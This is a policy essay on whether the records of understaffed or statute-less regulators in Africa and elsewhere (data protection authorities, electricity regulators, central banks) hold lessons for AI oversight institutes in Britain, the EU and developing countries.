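AI bodies are too new to show what happens to an empty office over five or ten years, but African data protection authorities have a longer record. Kenya's Data Protection Act came into force on 25 November 2019, and the first commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, took office almost a year later, on 16 November 2020. Yet the Public Service Commission had only seven days to advertise the post and, once it had the applications, 21 days to nominate three candidates. Nyamu's AI bill copied these deadlines almost exactly, so a future AI commissioner might take just as long to be appointed.

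Kassait's office then needed regulations, most of which took effect in early 2022. In December 2022 it imposed its first fine, 5 million shillings, on the phone maker Oppo for using a photograph without permission. In September 2023 it fined a digital lender, a school and a nightclub a total of 9.4 million shillings.

Courts and campaigners enforced Kenya's act while the regulator was still hiring. The government had collected personal data for a national identity card in 2019 and began issuing the cards two days after Kassait took office. The Katiba Institute, a civil society group, sued, and in October 2021 the High Court annulled the rollout because the government had not carried out the risk assessment that the act required. A country without independent judges, or without a group able to pay lawyers, could not count on such enforcement.

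Nigeria set up its data protection body before passing a law to establish it. President Muhammadu Buhari created the Nigeria Data Protection Bureau by executive decision in February 2022, with Vincent Olatunji at its head. The bureau applied a 2019 regulation that another agency had issued, and lawyers questioned the bureau's authority to do so. On 12 June 2023, President Bola Tinubu signed an act that turned the bureau into a statutory commission and kept its earlier decisions valid.

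The large public fines came after the act. In 2021, the agency that issued the 2019 regulation fined an online lender 10 million naira, about $24,000. In August 2024, the commission fined Fidelity Bank 555.8 million naira, about $360,000. In February 2025, it demanded $32.8 million from Meta. Meta went to court, and by October the two sides were negotiating a settlement.

The act can explain only part of the increase. It gave the commission a stronger legal position in court, which matters against a company like Meta, but by 2024 the staff also had more experience and the naira had lost much of its value. The maximum penalty does not explain the increase, because for large companies the old regulation and the act both set it at 10 million naira or 2 percent of annual revenue, whichever is higher. Nor does a change of leader, because Olatunji stayed in charge.

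South Africa had the longest wait. The president signed its data protection law in November 2013, and the sections creating an Information Regulator took effect the following April, but the regulator's first five members did not start until December 2016. Most of the law's duties began in July 2020, and companies then had another year to comply. The regulator spent its first four and a half years drafting regulations and giving advice. It could not fine anyone when a leak in October 2017 exposed the identity numbers of more than 30 million people.

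| | Law signed | First head | Powers fully usable | First prominent fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | November 2019 | November 2020 | November 2020 | December 2022 |
| Nigeria | June 2023 | February 2022 | June 2023 | August 2024 |
| South Africa | November 2013 | December 2016 | July 2021 | July 2023 |

In the table, a regulator's powers count as fully usable once it has both a head and the legal right to punish. From that point, Kenya took 25 months to reach its first prominent fine, South Africa 24 and Nigeria 14. South Africa's long preparation therefore saved it only one month compared with Kenya, which had none. Nigeria's shorter preparation may have helped more, perhaps because the bureau was already handling real complaints. Three countries are too few to settle this, and fines are a crude measure because they miss the work of a regulator that quietly persuades companies to comply.

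South Africa's regulator imposed its first fine, 5 million rand, on the Department of Justice, which had ignored an order to improve its security after a cyberattack. The fine was brave because the regulator's budget passes through that department.

In 2018 an observer could have called South Africa's regulator a case of isomorphic mimicry, since it had a European-style law, distinguished members and no power to punish anyone, but five years later it was fining a government department. Other laws went unenforced for longer. Cape Verde passed a data protection law in 2001 but had no working authority until 2015, and the Seychelles never brought its 2003 act into force and replaced it twenty years later. Kimumwe counts 40 African countries with data protection laws, including some whose regulators have little ability to apply them. Many of the authorities have no clear source of funding, and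 many answer to political appointees rather than to parliament.

### Electricity regulators in 28 developing economies

A larger comparison comes from electricity, where many developing countries created regulators in the 1990s. *The Impact of Regulatory Governance and Privatization on Electricity Industry Generation Capacity in Developing Economies* (Cubbin and Stern, 2006) followed 28 countries from 1980 to 2001 to test whether those with better regulatory arrangements ended up with more generating capacity per person. The theory was that investors build power stations only where they trust the rules on prices.

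They gave each country a score from zero to four, with one point for each feature of its regulation:

- a law on electricity regulation
- a regulator separate from the ministry
- funding from licence fees instead of the government's budget
- freedom to pay staff outside the civil service scale

Cubbin and Stern compared each country mainly with itself over time, which removes the influence of fixed factors such as rivers or coal. They also controlled for privatisation and competition. A rise in score from zero to four was associated with roughly 15 to 25 percent more generating capacity per person in the long run. The difference kept growing for more than ten years, which suggests that investors wait to see how a regulator behaves before they trust it.

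The obvious difficulty is reverse causation. A government that already expects foreign companies to build power stations may pass a regulatory law because those companies ask for one, in which case the expected investment caused the law. Cubbin and Stern tested for this statistically, and their result held. It is harder to rule out a third cause, such as a capable finance minister who attracts investors and also sets up a good regulator. Zhang, Parker and Kirkpatrick (2008) studied 36 developing and transitional countries and found that competition had a clearer effect than regulation, which brought no obvious gains on its own but sometimes helped in combination with other reforms.

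The score covers law, independence, money and the ability to recruit, all of which matter to an AI oversight body. But it records only what the rules allow. A regulator that is free to pay high salaries gets the point even if it has hired nobody, and a vacancy at the top does not affect the score. Countries also tended to adopt several features at once, because the same law often created the regulator and gave it its fees. With only 28 countries, it is difficult to tell how much each feature contributed.

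The study therefore supports giving a regulator a law, secure funding and time together, but does not show that any one of them would work alone. The data protection cases show that an authority can wait years for a leader or for its powers and still recover. They are weaker evidence about staff, because the authorities grew while their legal position was changing. These findings may not apply to governments that supervise frontier developers, because those governments face different shortages.

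### A shortage of capacity or of money?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, dispute that a lack of capacity is the underlying problem. Both work with Eticas, an organisation that audits AI systems. Over ten years, they counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, while Latin American governments alone have at least 234 documented algorithms. They argue that people learn to do audits when somebody pays for the work, and that almost nobody pays for it. Brazil's AI plan, for example, commits about $4.25 billion through 2028 and sets aside less than 0.5% of it for oversight.

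They want the development banks and charities that finance many of these systems to require an independent audit as a condition of funding. Eticas would presumably gain customers from this, but its record gives the proposal some support. Without needing an AI regulator, the Inter-American Development Bank commissioned Eticas to audit software that Brazilian hospitals used to predict which patients would get worse. The audit found gaps in the protection of patients' data, and the bank and Eticas published it in 2021.

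Other cases in the same paper show that funding alone is not enough. Eticas audited a system that scored 3.9 million children in an unnamed Latin American country for their risk of harm, and found that it mostly detected poverty. Nobody released the report. Amnesty International had the funds to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access to it. In Buenos Aires, it took a court order to establish that the city's facial recognition system, which was supposed to look only for fugitives, had been used to search for more than 15,000 other people.

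A lender could require access and publication in the loan agreement, which would partly substitute for a statute while the loan lasted. But Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock blame such conditions for much of the mimicry they describe. If a lender asks only whether an audit has taken place, a ministry can easily find someone to write a reassuring one. The lender would have to read the audit and be willing to withhold the next payment over its findings.

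## Where does the comparison with weak-capacity states fail?

People who cite empty commissions in Africa or Asia as a warning to London and Brussels seldom set out the whole argument. It has four steps:

1. In weak-capacity states, oversight bodies without a law, a head or staff did not function.
2. Bodies that oversee frontier AI lack some of these things.
3. Whatever stopped the bodies in weak-capacity states will also stop the AI bodies.
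4. So the AI bodies will not function until they have a law, a head and staff.

Most people leave out the claim that the cause is the same in both places, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

AI bodies do lack some of these things, but the cases are very different. The British institute has a director and over a hundred technical staff but no statute, while the European AI Office has a statute but too few engineers. Austria is bound by the AI Act but has no authority to enforce most of it. In the argument, all three count as the same problem with the same solution.

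### Did the bodies in weak-capacity states fail for lack of these things?

Some African data protection regulators started late or did part of their work, so it is too strong to say that they did not function. South Africa's regulator could not fine anyone until its powers took effect. But Nigeria's worked before it had an act of its own, and a Kenyan court enforced that country's data protection act while the regulator was still hiring.

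The way people choose examples also skews the comparison. Suppose 50 countries each create a regulator, 20 of them without a statute. Ten of the 20 regulators without a statute fail, as do 15 of the 30 with one. Half of each group fails, so the statute makes no difference. But a researcher who collects only failures will find ten regulators without a statute and may well blame the missing law. Researchers seldom write case studies of small units that do useful work inside a ministry, so the published examples probably make such units look worse than they are.

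A fair test needs successes as well as failures. Central banks allow such a test because almost every country has a central bank and economists know the inflation rate in both good and bad years.

### What central banks show about law and practice

A government short of cash may press its central bank to lend it newly created money, which pushes up prices. Many countries therefore have laws that help the bank refuse. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) tested whether such laws were associated with lower inflation in 72 countries, 21 industrial and 51 developing, between 1950 and 1989.

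They scored each bank's law from 0 to 1 on 16 points, such as how long the governor serves, who can dismiss him and how much the bank may lend to the government. To measure independence in practice, they counted how often the governor changed, because a governor whom ministers replace every year can hardly resist them. They also sent specialists a questionnaire and got usable answers for 23 countries.

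The two groups of countries looked similar on paper in the 1980s, with median scores of 0.33 and 0.34, but they differed a great deal in practice. Argentine law gave the central bank governor a four-year term, but by custom he offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and the average governor lasted about a year. In every industrial country, the average governor lasted at least five years.

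Cukierman and colleagues measured inflation as the share of its value that money loses in a year, so that a few cases of extreme inflation would not dominate the results. If prices double, money loses half its value. In industrial countries, a better legal score went with lower inflation. They estimated that moving from Britain's score of 0.27 to West Germany's 0.69 went with money losing about 2.5 percentage points less of its value each year. In developing countries, the legal score had no detectable effect, but governor turnover had a large one. If governors lasted two years on average instead of five, money lost about 8 percentage points more of its value each year.

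Almost all of the effect in industrial countries came from the law's limits on lending to the government. Rules about the governor's appointment and the bank's objectives had no measurable additional effect. For AI oversight, this suggests that a precise power or prohibition may matter more than a clause declaring a body independent.

The turnover figures have a weakness, because a government may dismiss a governor for letting prices rise. Turnover in one decade predicted inflation in the next, and inflation predicted later turnover, so the causation probably runs both ways. A governor can also keep his job for years by obeying the government, and the low turnover would then make the bank look independent. The legal scores raise a similar doubt. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* explains critics' argument that countries that want a stable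 economy may create independent banks for that reason, and might have had low inflation anyway.

Later research has challenged the result for developing countries. Garriga and Rodriguez (2019), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that more legal independence was associated with lower inflation. The effect was stronger in more democratic countries but also appeared in undemocratic ones. *Long Run Inflation*, a working paper on central bank reforms, found much larger effects in the long run than in the short run, and larger effects in developing countries than elsewhere. The data from 1992 stop just before many developing countries rewrote their central bank laws, which may explain part of the difference.

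If the 1992 result is right and the law made little difference in developing countries, a missing law is probably not why their institutions failed, and those failures are poor evidence that Britain needs an AI statute. If the newer results are right, the law matters in both industrial and developing countries, and the comparison with AI is more useful. In either case, the industrial countries in the sample are better evidence for Britain than Argentina is.

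The evidence from central bank lending limits applies only partly to AI oversight. A central bank knows when the government asks for a loan and can obey the limit by refusing, whereas an AI oversight body has to find out what a private company is doing inside its laboratory.

### Regulators in Western Europe

The law should be most likely to shape practice in Western Europe. Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, compared 16 regulators there to see whether those with more independence in law also had more in practice. He used fuzzy-set analysis, a method for small samples that scores how far each case belongs to a group, such as "independent in practice", instead of sorting cases by yes or no. Researchers use these scores to test whether a condition is necessary (always present when the result occurs) or sufficient (always followed by the result). Independence in law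 was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. The regulator's age, its membership of European networks and the number of political actors who could block a decision mattered more.

*The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes a measure of regulators' independence in practice. The indicators included how often people moved between the regulator and politics, how often regulators and politicians met, whether appointments followed party lines and how much politicians influenced the budget. Among the 16 regulators, differences in legal independence accounted for only about 5 percent of the differences in practice. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, had more independence in practice than its law suggested, while the Dutch telecoms regulator had less than its law suggested.

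A law might help regulators even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient, just as smoking greatly raises the risk of lung cancer although some non-smokers get it and many smokers don't. With only 16 cases, the study also had a margin of error wide enough to include both no relationship and a strong one. Most important for AI, every regulator in the sample was formally independent to some degree. The study therefore compares stronger and weaker legal protection, and cannot show what happens to a body with no statute.

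In *Shall the law set them free*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) used a larger sample of 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries. They traced the careers of 321 chief executives and combined how long the chiefs lasted with how often a new chief arrived within six months of a change of government. After the 2004 Greek election, for example, the new government replaced the whole board of the financial markets regulator.

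In the study, independence on paper had a modest effect. The rule of law, meaning how far a country's people and government generally obey the law and respect its courts, had more than twice the effect. To make its regulator as independent as BaFin, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and give the regulator some of the strongest legal protection in the sample. The finding about paper independence is somewhat fragile, because it appears only after adjusting for the other factors and weakens when the six-month window is extended to nine or twelve months.

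Neither study measured whether the regulators did their jobs well. Gilardi and Maggetti note that Britain's Financial Services Authority had wide powers, more than 2,500 staff and real independence from ministers, yet critics blamed its "light-touch" approach for failing to prevent the financial crisis. A regulator can therefore fail even if it meets all the argument's conditions and operates in a country with excellent courts.

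### Courts, other powers and foreign developers

Strong courts make an AI law more valuable, because a company that loses its case will usually pay the fine, but they also make the lack of a law more serious. In a country with weak courts, an official without legal authority may be able to close a business anyway, because nobody will stop him. In London or Washington, the business would go to court and probably win. A missing statute may therefore restrict a British institute more than it would a similar office in a state where officials can ignore the law.

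A rich state may not need an AI law for every task because it has other means of pressure. The comparison overlooks this when it equates having no AI law with having no power. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used an export statute to take two Anthropic models offline, and the federal government is also a large customer. Kenya could threaten to stop buying a frontier model, but its purchases are worth little to the developer.

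Rich countries, like poor ones, may have to oversee AI developers based abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, with offices and executives that American courts can reach. In September 2026, Britain learned that a White House request could interrupt its access to their models. In this respect Britain has more in common with Kenya than with the United States, although it can offer developers a larger market and better testers.

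What oversight bodies lack also differs by country. Money was the main obstacle to Kenya's AI plans. The British institute has money but no guaranteed access to unreleased models, and a larger budget would not secure that access. America's privacy board had a statute but lost its quorum because the president dismissed members. A country that copies a solution to a problem it does not have may spend years passing a law when it needed engineers, or hire engineers who have no legal right to examine the models.

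### Where the comparison holds

A state's capacity depends on the task as well as on its wealth. Germany can inspect restaurants far better than most weak-capacity states, but neither German nor Kenyan officials know much about an unreleased model. Developers employ more engineers than their regulators do, at higher salaries, and decide which incidents outsiders hear about. Deasey-Weinstein's *When the framework doesn't fit* reports that the EU set aside roughly €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act and still fell behind.

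Overloading a young institution is therefore a risk in Brussels too. If an office has a few dozen specialists to supervise every general-purpose model, they may learn to check that a document has arrived rather than whether it is true.

Oversight depends on a few politicians in rich states too. Britain recovered its access to American models largely because one minister lobbied for it, and his successor may be less interested. Laws offer limited protection against this. *The Sad Myth of Independent Agencies*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, describes an executive order directing the heads of independent US agencies to align their priorities with the administration's policy goals. The paper supports part of the order because the agencies have often analysed costs and benefits poorly. But AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* warns that closer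 White House review can tie regulation to shifting political priorities and make rules less predictable.

This is a milder form of the problem the Argentine central bank governor faced. His written term was four years, but his tenure depended on whether the next finance minister wanted him. The director of an AI institute without a statute doesn't even have a written term. Governor turnover was informative because the researchers could measure it over decades. Most AI institutes are about three years old, so it is too early to judge them by turnover.

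### Copying European law without European institutions

A law that suits the EU may not suit a state without the EU's institutions. Many governments start from the EU AI Act because it is the most detailed model available and they had little part in writing any other. Deasey-Weinstein cites a 2024 United Nations report which found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of the seven major international AI governance initiatives it examined outside the UN.

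Colombia may be about to make this mistake. In 2026 members of the Historic Pact, the party that left office that August, introduced Bill 025 in the House of Representatives. Much of it resembles the EU AI Act. It sorts AI systems by risk, requires impact assessments and human oversight, and provides for sanctions. The science ministry would become the national AI authority and could update the list of high-risk uses after public consultation.

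Arias Rivera (2026), in *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act*, argues that the bill leaves unclear who would do the work and with what resources. He makes a more original objection about companies that use models they did not build. Suppose a clinic in Medellín uses an American model to sort patients by urgency. Under the bill, it might have to assess and explain a system whose training data and internal safeguards it cannot see. The EU act puts much of this work on the provider and clearly applies to providers abroad, but he finds that the Colombian bill is less clear about whether it does. The authority might then punish the clinic because it is the only party the authority can reach.

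This criticism comes from an opponent of the bill's design, and nobody has yet seen the law in operation. Arias Rivera also gives no figures for the ministry's staff or budget. An existing ministry at least has a head and employees on the first day, and Kenya's proposed AI commissioner would have started with less. The drawback is that a minister would decide which systems face the heaviest duties. Arias Rivera proposes beginning with health, justice, security, surveillance and public services, and matching each company's duties to its actual control over the model.

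Brazil has a similar bill and a longer record to judge it by. *Regulation of artificial intelligence* (Serra et al., 2025) compared official documents from eight jurisdictions and concluded that Brazil was copying European rules partly to gain legitimacy. Brazil's data protection authority has little money and few technical staff, and judges often step in where a regulator should have acted. The article recommends building institutions first and cites India, Mexico and Chile as more cautious examples. Those countries chose a different order, but the comparison of documents doesn't show that their citizens ended up better protected.

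Newer research on central banks casts doubt on the idea that institutions must always come before laws. Developing countries adopted laws like those of richer countries, and inflation seems to have fallen, though much of the benefit came years later. South Africa's data protection regulator also built up its capacity after its law was passed. A copied law may do some good if it starts with duties that existing bodies can enforce, and if the government hires people before it adds more duties.

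Technical knowledge would remain scarce even with a gradual start. Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* (2025) notes that many countries in the region lack the expertise to audit AI systems, and proposes national AI safety units and training for regulators. But a new unit may simply hire the few specialists who already work for the data protection authority, which would not add to the country's expertise.

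The Cayman Islands have decided against creating a separate AI regulator. The territory has 89,000 people and a small civil service, and Deasey-Weinstein, who leads the AI work of its digital strategy taskforce, thinks a new body would be illogical at that scale. She wants to train the existing financial regulator and the ombudsman to handle AI. Officials can put every relevant decision-maker in one room and test an approach within months. They also learn from colleagues in places like Malta, Singapore and the Isle of Man.

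The Cayman Islands' plan suits an economy built on finance, because a bank that wants to keep its licence has a good reason to answer the regulator's questions about AI. It is less clear who would question a school or a private clinic. The account also comes from the official responsible for the plan, and there are no results yet. The territory is wealthy, has established courts, and lacks people more than money or law, so its approach may be more useful to Malta than to Bangladesh.

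### Taking away the statute

How much a law matters to an oversight body depends heavily on what else the body has. An institute might have a hundred engineers, a secure laboratory and a statute that lets it demand documents and test unreleased models. An office might have a similar statute but only one commissioner and no budget. If parliament repealed both statutes, the institute would still have its engineers and laboratory, while the office would have only its commissioner.

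| Task | Staffed institute after the repeal | Unfunded office after the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Publish research | Continues | Still does none |
| Test models on public sale | Continues | Still does none |
| Test unreleased models | Only if the developer agrees | Still does none |
| Demand documents | Can only ask for them | Can only ask, and has nobody to read them |
| Impose fines | Stops | Loses a power it could hardly have defended in court |

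A simple formula shows the difference in size:

useful work = capacity × (share of tasks companies agree to + share they refuse × legal power)

Suppose repealing the statute reduces legal power from 1 to 0, and companies still agree to 60 percent of the tasks. If the institute's capacity is 0.8, its useful work falls from 0.8 to 0.48. If the office's capacity is 0.05, its useful work falls from 0.05 to 0.03. Both fall by 40 percent, but the public loses sixteen times as much useful work from the institute as from the office.

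If Parliament instead kept both statutes and took away the institute's funding, the engineers there would leave within a year or so, and the institute would look much like the office. Even a few good engineers would help the office more than a better statute would.

The formula leaves out two things. First, companies are more likely to agree to tests by skilled engineers than by a commissioner with no laboratory, so the share of voluntary work would differ between the two bodies. Second, if the statute also contained duties for companies, a citizen or campaign group could perhaps enforce them in court while the office was empty, as happened in Kenya. Repealing the statute would then do more harm than the table suggests.

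### When does a lesson transfer?

A lesson from one country is useful in another if the same shortage would stop the same task and the second country has no other way to do that task. Where the lesson depends on the courts, those in both countries must also treat the law similarly. The evidence should include bodies that succeeded; otherwise, nobody can tell whether a missing law or leader caused the others to fail.

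Kenya's data protection office passes most of these tests on one point. Kenya and the United States differ in wealth, but the laws that created this office and the American consumer bureau both made important work depend on a single appointment. An Australian drafter can therefore learn from Kenya's case to provide for an acting head.

Nigeria's experience with Meta is also relevant abroad, because a large company will look for a flaw in a regulator's legal authority wherever it expects courts to consider the argument. A firm statutory basis is therefore at least as important in Britain as in Nigeria. But the Nigerian regulator wanted to punish a company, so we can learn little from its experience about voluntary testing, such as a British engineer testing a model that the developer chose to send her.

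Rwanda's AI plan is short of money. The British institute has a budget, so it doesn't face the same problem, but the Irish regulators could, because they have to enforce the AI Act from their existing budgets.
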